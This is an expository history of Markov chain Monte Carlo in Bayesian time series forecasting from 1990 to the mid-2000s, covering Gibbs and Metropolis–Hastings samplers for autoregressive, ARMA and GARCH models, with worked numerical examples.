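# Markov Chain Monte Carlo in Bayesian Time Series Forecasting, 1990 to the Mid-2000s

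## Bayesian forecasts and the integrals they require

A Bayesian forecast is a probability distribution over the future values of a series, such as next quarter's inflation or tomorrow's return on a share. The distribution accounts for both future shocks and uncertainty about the model's parameters, the fixed numbers that govern how the series behaves. The forecast is easy to write as a formula, but computing it requires an integral over every unknown parameter, and for most models that forecasters care about, that integral can't be solved on paper. From about 1990, forecasters approximated these integrals mostly with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of simulation methods that physicists had introduced in 1953.

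### What a Bayesian forecast averages

Write $y_{1:T}$ for the observations up to date $T$ and $\theta$ for the parameters. The forecaster starts with a prior distribution $p(\theta)$, which describes how plausible each parameter value is before the data arrive, and a model. The model supplies the likelihood $p(y_{1:T}\mid\theta)$, the probability density of the observed data under each value of $\theta$. Bayes' theorem combines the two into the posterior distribution, which describes the parameters after the forecaster has taken the data into account:

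$$p(\theta\mid y_{1:T})=\frac{p(y_{1:T}\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(y_{1:T})}.$$

The denominator does not depend on $\theta$. It is a constant that makes the posterior integrate to one, but computing it requires integrating the numerator over all parameter values, which is usually intractable. The forecaster therefore typically knows the posterior only up to a constant, as the likelihood times the prior.

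As Geweke and Whiteman (2006), in *Bayesian Forecasting*, put the matter, a forecast needs no new principle, because future values are simply more unknowns. The distribution of the next observation given the past is the predictive distribution,

$$p(y_{T+1}\mid y_{1:T})=\int p(y_{T+1}\mid\theta,y_{1:T})\;p(\theta\mid y_{1:T})\,d\theta .$$

Each value of $\theta$ gives a forecast distribution for $y_{T+1}$, and the integral averages these distributions, weighting each by the posterior probability of its $\theta$.

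Suppose, for example, that a country's growth rate is 4 points above its long-run average, and that next year's gap equals $\phi$ times this year's gap plus a normal random shock with a standard deviation of 1 point. Suppose also that $\phi$ is either 0.5, with posterior probability 0.7, or 0.9, with probability 0.3. The forecast gap is centred on 2.0 points if $\phi$ is 0.5 and on 3.6 if $\phi$ is 0.9. The predictive distribution mixes the two normal distributions in proportions of 70 to 30, so its mean is 2.48. Its variance is 1 from the shock plus $0.7\times0.3\times1.6^2\approx0.54$ from uncertainty about $\phi$, which gives a standard deviation of about 1.24. A plug-in forecast, which treats a single estimate as if it were the truth, might use the posterior mean $\phi=0.62$. It would have the same mean but a standard deviation of 1, which is too narrow by about a fifth.

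The two forecasts are nearly the same when the series is long enough to estimate the parameters precisely, but they differ noticeably when the series is short or the model has many parameters.

### What forecasters could compute before 1990

If a parameter has only two candidate values, the integral is a sum of two terms. In practice, parameters are continuous and there are usually several, so forecasters needed a numerical method unless the integral happened to have an exact solution.

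Exact formulas came from conjugate priors, which combine with the likelihood to give a posterior of known form. The oldest example is Thomas Bayes's own, with which *Computing Bayes* (Martin, Frazier and Robert, 2022) opens its history. Given $x$ successes in $n$ independent trials and a uniform prior on the success probability $\theta$, the posterior is a Beta distribution, proportional to $\theta^{x}(1-\theta)^{n-x}$. The predictive probability that the next trial succeeds is $(x+1)/(n+2)$. After 7 successes in 10 trials, this is 0.67, compared with a plug-in value, $x/n$, of 0.70. Bayes also wanted the probability that $\theta$ lies between two given limits, but when successes and failures were both numerous, he could find only upper and lower bounds for it.

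For time series, the great success of conjugacy was the dynamic linear model, which Mike West and Jeff Harrison set out at length in a 1989 textbook. In its simplest form a series fluctuates around a level that itself drifts:

$$y_t=\mu_t+v_t,\qquad \mu_t=\mu_{t-1}+w_t ,$$

where $v_t$ and $w_t$ are independent normal shocks with variances $V$ and $W$. Say the forecaster's belief about yesterday's level is normal with mean $m$ and variance $C$. Then the forecast for $y_t$ is normal with mean $m$ and variance $C+W+V$. Once $y_t$ arrives, the belief about the level is normal again, with mean $m+A(y_t-m)$, where $A=(C+W)/(C+W+V)$. A noisy series (large $V$) makes $A$ small, and the forecaster largely ignores each surprise; a fast-drifting level makes $A$ large. The whole thing is arithmetic, and a forecaster in the 1970s could run it on almost any machine.

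The closed form requires the forecaster to know the variances already. West and Harrison partly relaxed this requirement with a conjugate prior for an unknown $V$. This works if $W$ has a fixed relation to $V$, which they set through a "discount factor" that the forecaster chooses in advance. If $W$ also has its own prior, the forecast no longer has a closed form. The same is true of most models in which unknown parameters multiply one another or multiply hidden quantities. In *Bayesian Forecasting in Economics and Finance*, Martin, Frazier and colleagues (2023) judge that conjugate setups may suit some simple problems with few parameters but are certainly not broadly applicable.

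When the integral had no formula, the obvious alternative was a grid. The forecaster chose a set of values for each parameter, evaluated likelihood times prior at every combination, and replaced the integral with a weighted sum. This works well with one or two parameters, but the number of combinations is the number of values per parameter raised to the power of the number of parameters. The table below assumes 20 values per parameter and a machine that evaluates 1,000 combinations a second, which is generous for the 1980s because each evaluation requires a pass through the whole data set.

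| Parameters | Grid points | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | under half a second |
| 4 | 160,000 | about 3 minutes |
| 6 | 64 million | about 18 hours |
| 8 | 25.6 billion | about 10 months |
| 10 | 10.2 trillion | about 320 years |

A vector autoregression predicts several series jointly from the past values of all of them. Even a small one, with three series and two lags, has 27 unknowns, and its grid would have about $10^{35}$ points.

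Gaussian quadrature improves on a plain grid by placing a few points where a roughly normal posterior needs them. Tanner and Wong (2010), in *From EM to Data Augmentation*, record that Adrian Smith and his co-workers reported success with it in 1985 on problems with up to six dimensions. At the Valencia meeting on Bayesian statistics in June 1987, forecasters presented separate papers applying numerical integration to autoregressions, to models with moving-average terms and to state-space models (models in which the observations depend on a hidden state that evolves over time). Others used Laplace's method, which replaces the posterior with a normal curve fitted at its peak. Its accuracy depends on the length of the series, so a forecaster with forty observations cannot get a better answer by computing more.

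Random sampling was an alternative to the grid. If a forecaster could draw $\theta^{(1)},\dots,\theta^{(M)}$ independently from the posterior, the average of the corresponding forecasts would approximate the predictive density, with an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{M}$ however many parameters there are. Halving the error takes four times as many draws, whereas on a basic grid with $p$ parameters it takes $2^p$ times as many points.

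The trouble is that nobody can draw directly from most posteriors. Importance sampling gets round this by drawing from some other distribution $q(\theta)$, the proposal, and correcting with weights:

$$\hat p(y_{T+1}\mid y_{1:T})=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,p(y_{T+1}\mid\theta^{(i)},y_{1:T})}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\frac{p(y_{1:T}\mid\theta^{(i)})\,p(\theta^{(i)})}{q(\theta^{(i)})}.$$

In importance sampling, the unknown constant cancels between the numerator and denominator of the estimate. Teun Kloek and Herman van Dijk brought the method into Bayesian econometrics in 1978, and by the late 1980s it was a standard tool. Hastings had already warned in *Monte Carlo sampling methods using Markov chains and their applications* (1970) that in many dimensions the weights may all be extremely small, or a few may be extremely large, so that a few draws determine the estimate.

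Importance sampling quickly becomes inefficient as the number of parameters grows. Suppose the posterior is an independent standard normal in each parameter, and the proposal has the right shape and centre but 1.5 times the standard deviation, which would be an excellent guess in practice. The effective sample size (the squared sum of the weights over the sum of their squares) is the usual measure of how many equally weighted draws a weighted sample is worth. Here it is 83% of the draws with one parameter, 16% with ten, and about 0.01% with fifty, so with fifty parameters 100,000 draws are worth about ten. A proposal that is too narrow is worse, because the variance of the weights becomes infinite once its standard deviation falls to about 70% of the posterior's. The forecaster therefore has to know the posterior quite well before computing it. Particle filters later revived the method by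 applying it to one new observation at a time.

### Drawing from the posterior with a Markov chain

MCMC uses a Markov chain instead of independent draws. A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the next value depends only on the current one. In many chains, the share of time spent at each value approaches a fixed distribution as the chain runs, wherever it started. The forecaster designs a chain whose fixed distribution is the posterior.

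In the growth example, suppose the likelihood times the prior is 14 at $\phi=0.5$ and 6 at $\phi=0.9$. The posterior probabilities are then 0.7 and 0.3, but the chain runs without using them. At each step, it proposes switching to the other value. If the other value has the higher product, the chain switches. If it has the lower product, the chain switches with probability equal to the ratio of the products, here $6/14$, and otherwise stays and counts the current value again. When the chain spends 70% of its time at 0.5, it moves from 0.5 to 0.9 on $0.7\times 6/14=30\%$ of steps and moves back on another 30%, so the 70–30 split persists.

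Counting the repeats is essential. Without them the record would simply alternate between the two values and make them look equally likely.

If this chain starts at 0.9, the probability that it is at 0.5 is 0 at the start and 1, 0.57, 0.76 and 0.68 after the next four steps, and it approaches 0.7 as the chain continues. Because the first few steps still depend on the starting point, practitioners discard an initial stretch of any run, called the burn-in.

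The general version is the Metropolis–Hastings step. From the current $\theta$, draw a candidate $\theta'$ from a proposal distribution $q(\theta'\mid\theta)$, and accept it with probability

$$\alpha=\min\left\{1,\;\frac{p(y_{1:T}\mid\theta')\,p(\theta')\;q(\theta\mid\theta')}{p(y_{1:T}\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\;q(\theta'\mid\theta)}\right\}.$$

If the proposal is rejected, the chain repeats $\theta$. The constant $p(y_{1:T})$ cancels from the numerator and denominator of the ratio. The $q$ terms correct for asymmetric proposals. If the chain is more likely to propose $\theta'$ from $\theta$ than $\theta$ from $\theta'$, these terms lower the acceptance ratio for $\theta'$. When proposals are symmetric, as when the candidate is the current value plus a symmetric random perturbation, the $q$ terms cancel and the rule reduces to the one in the example.

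The Gibbs sampler takes another route. Split the unknowns into blocks $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_k$ and choose starting values. One full pass, or sweep, then consists of these draws:

1. $\theta_1$ from its distribution given the data and the current values of $\theta_2,\dots,\theta_k$;
2. $\theta_2$ from its distribution given the data, the new $\theta_1$ and the current $\theta_3,\dots,\theta_k$;
3. and so on up to $\theta_k$, given the data and the new values of all the others.

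Updating the blocks in turn leaves the joint posterior unchanged. If the current values are a draw from the joint posterior, replacing one block with a fresh draw from its exact conditional distribution given the rest produces another draw from the same posterior, and so does every later replacement in the sweep. Further conditions are needed for the chain to reach the posterior from an arbitrary start, and theorists worked these out in detail in the 1990s.

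Gibbs sampling is useful because conditional distributions are often standard even when the joint distribution is not. Suppose we have $n$ normal observations with unknown mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, a normal prior on $\mu$ with mean $m_0$ and variance $v_0$, and an independent inverse-gamma prior on $\sigma^2$ with parameters $a$ and $b$. The joint posterior has no standard form. But given $\sigma^2$, the mean is normal with variance $1/(1/v_0+n/\sigma^2)$, centred on a weighted average of $m_0$ and the sample mean. Given $\mu$, the variance is inverse-gamma with parameters $a+n/2$ and $b+\tfrac12\sum(y_t-\mu)^2$. A program for this model alternates between draws from these two distributions, using standard random number generators.

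The Gibbs sampler is a special case of Metropolis–Hastings in which each proposal is drawn from the exact conditional distribution, so the acceptance ratio always equals one. In practice, people combine the two by using a Metropolis–Hastings step within the Gibbs cycle to update any block whose conditional distribution cannot be sampled with a standard generator. A good proposal is easier to find for this step than for importance sampling from the full posterior, because it only has to match a low-dimensional distribution.

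The drawback for the forecaster is that the draws are dependent. Hastings demonstrated the problem in 1970 by using a chain of 1,000 steps to estimate the mean of a standard normal distribution, which is zero. With proposed moves of up to 1 in either direction, he obtained −0.12 with an estimated standard error of 0.11. Independent draws would have had a standard error of 0.031. The ratio of the squared errors, about 13, estimates the inefficiency factor, which is the number of dependent draws that carry as much information as one independent draw. He then started the chain at 1 and reduced the maximum move to 0.001. The estimate was 1.001, with an estimated standard error of 0.002. It looked extremely precise because the chain had barely moved.

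### Why a method of 1953 reached statisticians around 1990

Metropolis, Rosenbluth and colleagues (1953) introduced the accept-or-reject rule in *Equation of State Calculations by Fast Computing Machines* to calculate the pressure of a substance made of interacting particles. They simulated 224 hard discs in a square on the MANIAC computer at Los Alamos, moving one at a time and undoing any move that made two discs overlap. The pressure calculation required an average over 448 coordinates, and a grid with just two values for each would have had about $10^{135}$ points. One cycle through all the discs took about three minutes. They discarded up to sixteen cycles as burn-in and kept 48 to 64, so each point on the pressure curve took four to five hours. They also noticed that the largest permitted step needs tuning, because the chain rejects most moves if it is too big and the configuration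 hardly changes if it is too small.

According to Gubernatis (2005), in *Marshall Rosenbluth and the Metropolis algorithm*, none of the algorithm's developers used it again, though it spread widely among physicists. Hastings introduced it to statistics in 1970, but few statisticians took it up. He generalised it to asymmetric proposals, stressed that it needs only ratios of the target density, and showed that a chain may update one coordinate at a time.

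The next advance came from image processing. In *Stochastic Relaxation, Gibbs Distributions, and the Bayesian Restoration of Images*, Geman and Geman (1984) treated the true picture behind a blurred and noisy one as the unknown in a Bayesian problem, and redrew each pixel in turn from its distribution given its neighbours. They called the procedure the Gibbs sampler, after the Gibbs distributions of statistical physics. Tanner and Wong (1987), in *The Calculation of Posterior Distributions by Data Augmentation*, applied a similar alternating procedure to ordinary statistical models. They added unobserved variables so that the parameters become easy to draw given those variables, and the variables easy to draw given the parameters.

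Gelfand and Smith's *Sampling Based Approaches to Calculating Marginal Densities* (1989), a technical report that became a journal article in 1990, persuaded statisticians to adopt the Gibbs sampler. Gelfand and Smith observed that statisticians seemed to have overlooked the sampler's potential for conventional problems, and they demonstrated it on a series of familiar models. They presented the method as easy to use and did not claim that it was efficient compared with expert numerical integration. A user had to understand the conditional distributions and be able to generate random numbers from them, but could skip the numerical analysis. Robert and Casella (2011), in *A Short History of Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, recall that the audience was shocked when Smith presented the general method at a workshop in Quebec in June 1989.

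The usual explanation for the 37-year delay is computing power. MANIAC took three minutes a cycle, so a run of 10,000 cycles would have taken three weeks. In a 1997 review of a book on MCMC, the statistician Robert Kass argued that the method became important when it did because in the early 1990s "large numbers of researchers could implement it on their desktops". Robert and Casella accept this in part, but also cite unfamiliarity with Markov chains and a reluctance to trust the method.

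Tanner and Wong argued in 2010 that Bayesians were slow to adopt Markov chain Monte Carlo because of the form of their problems, not because they lacked computing power. By 1987, they point out, research universities had long since moved from mainframes that billed for every second to departmental workstations that were essentially free to faculty, and anyone could leave a job running overnight or over a weekend. Yet leading Bayesians were still recommending quadrature, Laplace approximations and importance sampling. Some rejected random sampling altogether; Anthony O'Hagan published "Monte Carlo is fundamentally unsound" that year. Even Stuart Geman described his Monte Carlo methods as research tools, and as poor substitutes for dedicated algorithms where an application needed speed. Physicists simulated hundreds of identical particles under one law of interaction, whereas a typical posterior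 distribution had a few dissimilar parameters. On Tanner and Wong's account, someone first had to see that adding well-chosen variables would make it possible to sample such a posterior through a sequence of easy draws.

These two explanations answer slightly different questions. A determined statistician could have run a Gibbs sampler on the workstations of 1987, so hardware alone cannot explain why almost nobody tried. But Kass was writing about large numbers of researchers, and for them a cheap desktop machine was probably the deciding factor, especially since the method saves human effort by using computer time. Forecasters were among these researchers. Robert McCulloch and Ruey Tsay were already on the programme of a workshop on Bayesian simulation at Ohio State University in February 1991, with a paper on autoregressive time series. Martin and colleagues consider Siddhartha Chib's 1993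 article and McCulloch and Tsay's 1994 article the earliest to use Gibbs sampling for Bayesian estimation and prediction with time series.

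## From simulated parameters to a forecast in autoregressive models

An autoregression predicts a series from its own recent values. It was a natural early use of the Gibbs sampler in forecasting, because standard random number generators can handle each of its conditional distributions. With $p$ lags the model, AR($p$) for short, is

$$y_t=\phi_1y_{t-1}+\dots+\phi_py_{t-p}+e_t,\qquad e_t\sim N(0,\sigma^2),$$

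and the unknowns are the coefficients $\phi=(\phi_1,\dots,\phi_p)$ and the shock variance $\sigma^2$.

### The Gibbs sampler for an autoregression

Forecasters often take the first $p$ observations as given. What remains is an ordinary regression of each $y_t$ on the $p$ values before it. Put the $n=T-p$ remaining observations in a vector $y$ and their lagged values in a matrix $X$. Suppose the prior on $\phi$ is normal with mean $b_0$ and covariance matrix $B_0$, and the prior on $\sigma^2$ is an independent inverse-gamma with parameters $a$ and $b$. One sweep has the same two steps as the sampler for a normal mean and variance, with the coefficients in place of the mean:

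1. Given $\sigma^2$, draw $\phi$ from a normal distribution with covariance matrix $B_1=(B_0^{-1}+X'X/\sigma^2)^{-1}$ and mean $b_1=B_1(B_0^{-1}b_0+X'y/\sigma^2)$.
2. Given $\phi$, compute the residuals $e_t$ and draw $\sigma^2$ from an inverse-gamma distribution with parameters $a+n/2$ and $b+\tfrac12\sum e_t^2$.

The mean $b_1$ moves from the prior mean towards the least-squares estimate as the series gets longer or the shocks get smaller.

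The sum of squared residuals equals $y'y-2\phi'X'y+\phi'X'X\phi$, so the program needs only one pass through the data to compute $X'X$, $X'y$ and $y'y$. After that, each sweep takes a few operations on $p\times p$ matrices. R Documentation's *Fit Bayesian AR Model* describes a packaged version for R that defaults to 1,000 sweeps with a burn-in of 100.

MCMC is mostly unnecessary for this plain model. If the prior variance of the coefficients is proportional to $\sigma^2$, the prior is conjugate and a forecaster can draw from the posterior directly. *Multiperiod Bayesian Forecasts for AR Models* (Liu, 1994) describes how to draw the precision $1/\sigma^2$ from a gamma distribution, then $\phi$ from a normal distribution given that precision. Successive pairs of draws are independent, so the sampler needs no burn-in and has no mixing problems.

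The Gibbs sampler becomes useful once the model has another moving part. Chib (1993), in *Bayes regression with autoregressive errors*, took a regression $y_t=x_t'\beta+u_t$ whose errors $u_t$ follow an autoregression. With one lag, substituting for the errors gives

$$y_t-\phi y_{t-1}=(x_t-\phi x_{t-1})'\beta+e_t .$$

Here $\phi$ and $\beta$ multiply each other, and the joint posterior has no standard form. But if $\phi$ is known, the model is a linear regression in $\beta$, and if $\beta$ is known, the errors $u_t$ are known and follow a linear regression in $\phi$. The sampler cycles through a normal draw for $\beta$, a normal draw for $\phi$ and an inverse-gamma draw for $\sigma^2$. Chib stressed that the method handles long lags (one example has four) and needs no importance sampling function or other tuning constants. The same article covers Student-t errors, which allow for occasional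 large shocks. A Student-t shock is a normal shock whose variance has a random multiplier, so the sampler can treat the multipliers, one per date, as another block of unknowns.

McCulloch and Tsay (1994), in *Bayesian Analysis of Autoregressive Time Series via the Gibbs Sampler*, applied the sampler to series with missing values, outliers and sudden shifts in level. For example, suppose one observation is missing from an AR(1) with $\phi=0.8$ and $\sigma^2=1$, and its neighbours are 2 and 3. The missing value is then normal with mean $0.8\times(2+3)/(1+0.8^2)\approx2.44$ and variance $1/1.64\approx0.61$. The sampler draws a new value for the gap in every sweep and then updates the parameters as if the series were complete. Because this value changes from sweep to sweep, the parameter draws and the forecast include the uncertainty about it, which a single interpolation would leave out.

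### Simulating future paths

The sampler produces a long list of parameter draws. To forecast $h$ steps ahead, the forecaster takes one draw of $(\phi,\sigma^2)$, generates a random shock and computes $y_{T+1}$. The forecaster then treats that value as an observation, generates another shock, computes $y_{T+2}$, and so on to $y_{T+h}$, and repeats these steps for each parameter draw. Karlsson (2012) explains in *Forecasting with Bayesian Vector Autoregressions* that discarding the parameters and keeping the paths is enough to average over the posterior, and that the paths are draws from the joint predictive distribution of the next $h$ values.

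Even conjugate models need simulated paths to forecast more than one step ahead. With a conjugate prior, the one-step forecast has a Student-t distribution, but the two-step forecast involves squares and products of the coefficients and has no closed form. Liu notes that the exact density $k$ steps ahead requires a $(k-1)$-fold integral. Path simulation therefore predates MCMC in this field. Thompson and Miller proposed it for autoregressions in 1986, with 10,000 paths built on direct draws from a conjugate posterior. MCMC extended the method to posteriors that nobody could draw from directly.

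Because each path is a possible future of the whole series, a forecaster can use the paths to answer questions that separate forecasts for each date can't. The probability that output falls for two quarters running is the share of paths in which it does. A 95% interval at one date runs from roughly the 250th to the 9,750th of the 10,000 simulated values, sorted from lowest to highest. These end points are less precise than the mean. With 10,000 independent draws from a roughly normal distribution, the simulation error is 1% of the forecast's standard deviation for the mean and about 2.7% for either end of the interval.

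### A worked example

Take an AR(1) without an intercept, fix the shock variance at 1 and put a flat prior on $\phi$. Suppose the data give $\sum y_{t-1}^2=250$ and $\sum y_ty_{t-1}=200$, and the last observation is 3. The logarithm of the likelihood is, up to a constant,

$$-\tfrac12\left(250\,\phi^2-400\,\phi\right)=-125\,(\phi-0.8)^2+\text{constant},$$

so the posterior of $\phi$ is normal with mean $200/250=0.8$ and variance $1/250=0.004$, a standard deviation of about 0.063.

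One simulated path might use a draw of $\phi=0.86$ and shocks of 0.5 and −0.3. Its first two values are then $0.86\times3+0.5=3.08$ and $0.86\times3.08-0.3\approx2.35$. Another path, with a draw of $\phi=0.74$ and shocks of −1.1 and 0.4, goes to 1.12 and then to about 1.23.

In this model the variances can be worked out exactly, so there is something to check the simulation against. One step ahead, $y_{T+1}=3\phi+e_{T+1}$. Its variance is $9\times0.004+1=1.036$, and the plug-in forecast, which sets $\phi$ to 0.8, has variance 1. Two steps ahead,

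$$y_{T+2}=3\phi^2+\phi\,e_{T+1}+e_{T+2}.$$

The variance of $\phi^2$ is $4\times0.8^2\times0.004+2\times0.004^2\approx0.0103$, and the mean of $\phi^2$ is $0.64+0.004=0.644$. The forecast variance is therefore $9\times0.0103+0.644+1\approx1.736$, compared with 1.64 for the plug-in forecast.

In this case parameter uncertainty hardly matters. It widens a forecast interval by 1.8% at one step and 2.9% at two. But $\sum y_{t-1}^2=250$ corresponds to about 90 observations of a series like this one. With a tenth of the data, and so sums of 25 and 20, the estimate of $\phi$ is still 0.8 but its variance is 0.04:

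| Forecast | Variance, one step | Variance, two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in, $\phi=0.8$ | 1 | 1.64 |
| Posterior variance of $\phi$ 0.004 | 1.036 | 1.736 |
| Posterior variance of $\phi$ 0.04 | 1.36 | 2.63 |

With the short series, the proper interval is 17% wider than the plug-in interval at one step and 27% wider at two.

The one-step excess variance also depends on the last observed value. It is $y_T^2\times0.004$, which is zero if that value is zero and grows with its square. The speed at which a series returns to its average matters most to the forecaster when the series is far from it. The excess also increases with the number of coefficients. In a regression with $k$ coefficients and $n$ observations, the one-step excess variance averages $k/n$ of the shock variance over the sample points. That is about 1% for the AR(1) above and 13% for an equation with 13 coefficients and 100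 observations.

A program must use the same $\phi$ at every step of a path. If it draws a new $\phi$ at each step, the two-step variance in the example is 1.690 instead of 1.736, and roughly half of the effect of parameter uncertainty disappears. This error is easy to miss because the forecasts still look sensible.

Long horizons are harder to handle because, with the short series, about one draw of $\phi$ in six is above 1, and each of those draws implies a series that grows without limit. A draw of 1.2 turns a last value of 3 into an average of about 115 twenty steps later. The forecaster has to decide whether such paths belong in the forecast, because more simulation cannot settle it. A forecaster who believes the series is stationary (it keeps returning to a fixed average) can give zero prior probability to values of $\phi$ that would make it non-stationary, and the sampler then redraws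 $\phi$ until it gets an allowed value.

Liu's experiments fit this arithmetic. They compared path simulation with a shortcut that fixes the autoregressive coefficients at their posterior means, which gives a closed-form answer. The test series were simulated AR(1) data with one outside predictor and 50, 100 or 300 observations, plus US quarterly unemployment and output, and the horizons ran from six to twelve periods. The shortcut mostly gave a slightly narrower distribution, and at short horizons most of the differences were small. It did worst on a simulated series with $\phi=1$ and only 50 observations, where path simulation gave a forecast distribution skewed to the right, while the shortcut's is always symmetric. So for a long series and a forecast a few steps ahead, a careful forecaster in 1994 lost little by using plug-in methods.

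### Turning the draws into a forecast density

Martin and colleagues describe two ways to estimate the full density of $y_{T+1}$ from MCMC output when a forecaster needs more than its mean and an interval. The first averages the conditional densities, which in the AR(1) example are normal curves centred on $3\phi^{(i)}$, one for each draw $\phi^{(i)}$. The second simulates one future value per draw and smooths these values with a kernel density estimate, which replaces each value with a small bump and adds the bumps up.

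Smoothing increases the variance of the forecast because each bump has its own width. In the example, smoothing 1,000 simulated values with a normal kernel and a common rule of thumb for the width adds about 0.07 to a variance of 1.036. That is about twice the contribution of parameter uncertainty, which the simulation was meant to include. With 20,000 values, smoothing still adds about 0.02.

Krüger, Lerch and colleagues (2019), in *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output*, measured how much the choice between averaging conditional densities and smoothing simulated values matters. They generated artificial chains with the kind of dependence found in MCMC output, for a case in which the true predictive distribution is a Student-t with 14 degrees of freedom. They compared each estimate with the true distribution over 1,000 repetitions, using two standard scores. The logarithmic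 score depends only on the forecast density at the value that occurs. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the whole cumulative distribution with the outcome, so probability placed near the outcome improves the score. Averaging the conditional densities over 150 draws beat kernel smoothing of 20,000 simulated values on the CRPS, and 50 draws were enough to do so on the logarithmic score. The larger gap on the logarithmic score is unsurprising, since that score is sensitive to the tails, where a sample has few points to smooth.

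The chains in this test came from a simple formula rather than a working sampler, so Krüger and colleagues also tried the methods on real data. They forecast US output growth one quarter ahead for 74 quarters from 1996 to 2014, using an AR(1) whose shock variance switches between two levels. For each quarter they ran 16 separate chains and kept 40,000 draws from each. The true predictive distribution is unknown here, but a good method should give nearly the same score for every chain. The scores from averaging conditional densities varied least between chains at every sample size, and they also tended to be the best. Kernel smoothing did poorly with few draws.

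Averaging is more precise for the cumulative distribution because the simulated future values don't feed back into the parameter chain. Given the chain, they are independent draws from the conditional distributions, and averaging those distributions directly leaves out the noise the draws add. In the AR(1) example, if the chain for $\phi$ mixes badly and has an inefficiency factor of 20, the average of the conditional means $3\phi^{(i)}$ over $M$ draws has a simulation variance of $20\times0.036/M=0.72/M$, compared with $1.72/M$ for the average of the simulated values.

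The same calculation shows that slow mixing does little harm to some forecasts. New shocks account for most of the variation in the simulated values, so the inefficiency factor for their average is only 1.66, compared with 20 for $\phi$. A chain that is far too short to estimate a coefficient precisely may be long enough for a one-step forecast. This argument does not apply if the chain has missed part of the posterior.

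Averaging requires a conditional density that the program can evaluate. Autoregressions with normal shocks have one, since the forecast given the parameters is normal at every horizon. In the example, $y_{T+2}$ given $\phi$ is normal with mean $3\phi^2$ and variance $1+\phi^2$. A complicated function of future values may have no such formula. In that case, Krüger and colleagues recommend using the unsmoothed distribution of the simulated values, scored by the CRPS. They warn against the common practice of fitting a single normal curve to the simulated values, because that curve doesn't approach the predictive distribution as the number of draws grows, unless the predictive distribution is itself normal.

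### Moving-average terms and changing variances

Not every time series model splits into blocks with standard conditional distributions. An autoregressive moving-average (ARMA) model lets the previous shock affect today's value directly:

$$y_t=\phi y_{t-1}+e_t+\theta e_{t-1}.$$

The shocks are unobserved, so a program has to compute them one after another from $e_t=y_t-\phi y_{t-1}-\theta e_{t-1}$. Each shock then contains $\theta$ times the previous shock, which contains $\theta$ times the one before, so the sum of squares is a polynomial in $\theta$ of very high degree rather than the quadratic that a normal distribution requires. Once $\theta$ is known, $\phi$ and $\sigma^2$ can still be drawn from standard distributions, but $\theta$ cannot.

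Chib and Greenberg (1994), in *Bayes inference in regression models with ARMA (p, q) errors*, combined Gibbs sampling with Metropolis–Hastings steps and proved that the resulting chain converges to the right distribution. One way to build a good proposal is to replace each $e_t$ with its linear approximation in $\theta$ near the least-squares estimate, which makes the conditional distribution exactly normal. The sampler proposes from that normal distribution, and the accept-or-reject rule corrects for the approximation.

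Chib and Greenberg also stopped treating the initial observations as given, as Chib had done a year earlier. For a stationary AR(1), the first observation is normal with variance $\sigma^2/(1-\phi^2)$, which multiplies the posterior by

$$\sqrt{1-\phi^2}\;\exp\!\left\{-\frac{(1-\phi^2)\,y_1^2}{2\sigma^2}\right\}.$$

The conditional distribution of $\phi$ is no longer normal, but a Metropolis–Hastings step can easily sample from it. If the program proposes $\phi'$ from the old normal distribution, the acceptance ratio is this factor at $\phi'$ divided by its value at the current $\phi$. If $y_1=0$, a move from 0.8 to 0.9 has an acceptance probability of $\sqrt{0.19/0.36}\approx0.73$.

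Even one observation in a hundred sometimes determines whether a posterior exists. Palmer and Pettit (1996), in *Risks of Using Improper Priors with Gibbs Sampling and Autocorrelated Errors*, recall that when the errors of a regression were moderately to highly autocorrelated, researchers' estimates could be unstable and sometimes failed to converge. An improper prior is one that doesn't integrate to one, such as a flat prior over the whole real line.

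In the simplest case, a series with an unknown average $\beta$ and AR(1) errors, the sampler can spend a long time at values of $\beta$ far from the data. Given $\phi$ and a flat prior, it draws $\beta$ with standard deviation $\sigma/\{\sqrt n\,(1-\phi)\}$. With 90 observations and $\sigma=1$, this is 0.53 at $\phi=0.8$, 10.5 at 0.99 and 105 at 0.999. Once $\beta$ is far from the data, the errors $y_t-\beta$ are all large and have the same sign, like a series that never returns to zero. The next draw of $\phi$ is therefore close to 1 again, which lets the next $\beta$ also fall far from the data.

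A more serious problem than slow mixing arises if the priors on $\beta$ and $\phi$ are both flat and the first observation is taken as given. Integrating out $\beta$ then leaves a factor of $1/|1-\phi|$, whose integral near $\phi=1$ is infinite. The chain therefore has no joint posterior to converge to, even though each Gibbs step draws from a proper normal distribution. An informative prior on $\beta$ fixes this, as does including the density of the first observation. De Pooter, Segers and van Dijk, in a later working paper on Gibbs sampling in basic economic time series models, report a similar problem when much of the posterior lies near the boundary of the parameter space.

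Models of changing variance leave even fewer standard draws. Financial returns have calm spells and turbulent ones, and the GARCH model (generalised autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity) captures this by making today's variance depend on yesterday's return and yesterday's variance:

$$\sigma_t^2=\omega+\alpha y_{t-1}^2+\beta\sigma_{t-1}^2 .$$

Changing any one parameter changes the variance at every date, and none of the three has a conditional distribution of known form. Bauwens and Lubrano (1996), in *Bayesian Inference on GARCH Models using the Gibbs Sampler*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1998, kept the Gibbs sampler and computed each draw numerically. To draw $\alpha$, for example, the program does the following:

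1. Hold $\omega$ and $\beta$ at their current values and evaluate likelihood times prior at a set of grid points for $\alpha$.
2. Add up the areas under the curve through those points to get an approximate cumulative distribution, and rescale it to end at 1.
3. Draw a uniform random number between 0 and 1 and find the value of $\alpha$ at which the cumulative distribution reaches it.

The method needs no proposal distribution, and the user only has to choose a grid that covers the range where the posterior has any weight. However, the method needs many likelihood evaluations, each of which is a pass through the whole series. With 30 points per parameter, three parameters and 10,000 sweeps, the program makes 900,000 passes. A full three-dimensional grid would take only $30^3=27,000$, so the sampler needs more computation for the smallest GARCH model. With eight parameters, which a model soon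 reaches with a regression part and Student-t shocks, the sampler makes 2.4 million passes and a full grid would take about 656 billion.

A Metropolis–Hastings step needs only one new likelihood evaluation per proposal, if the forecaster can find a good proposal distribution. *Bayesian analysis of ARMA-GARCH models* (2000) used this method for regressions with ARMA-GARCH errors and illustrated it on simulated data.

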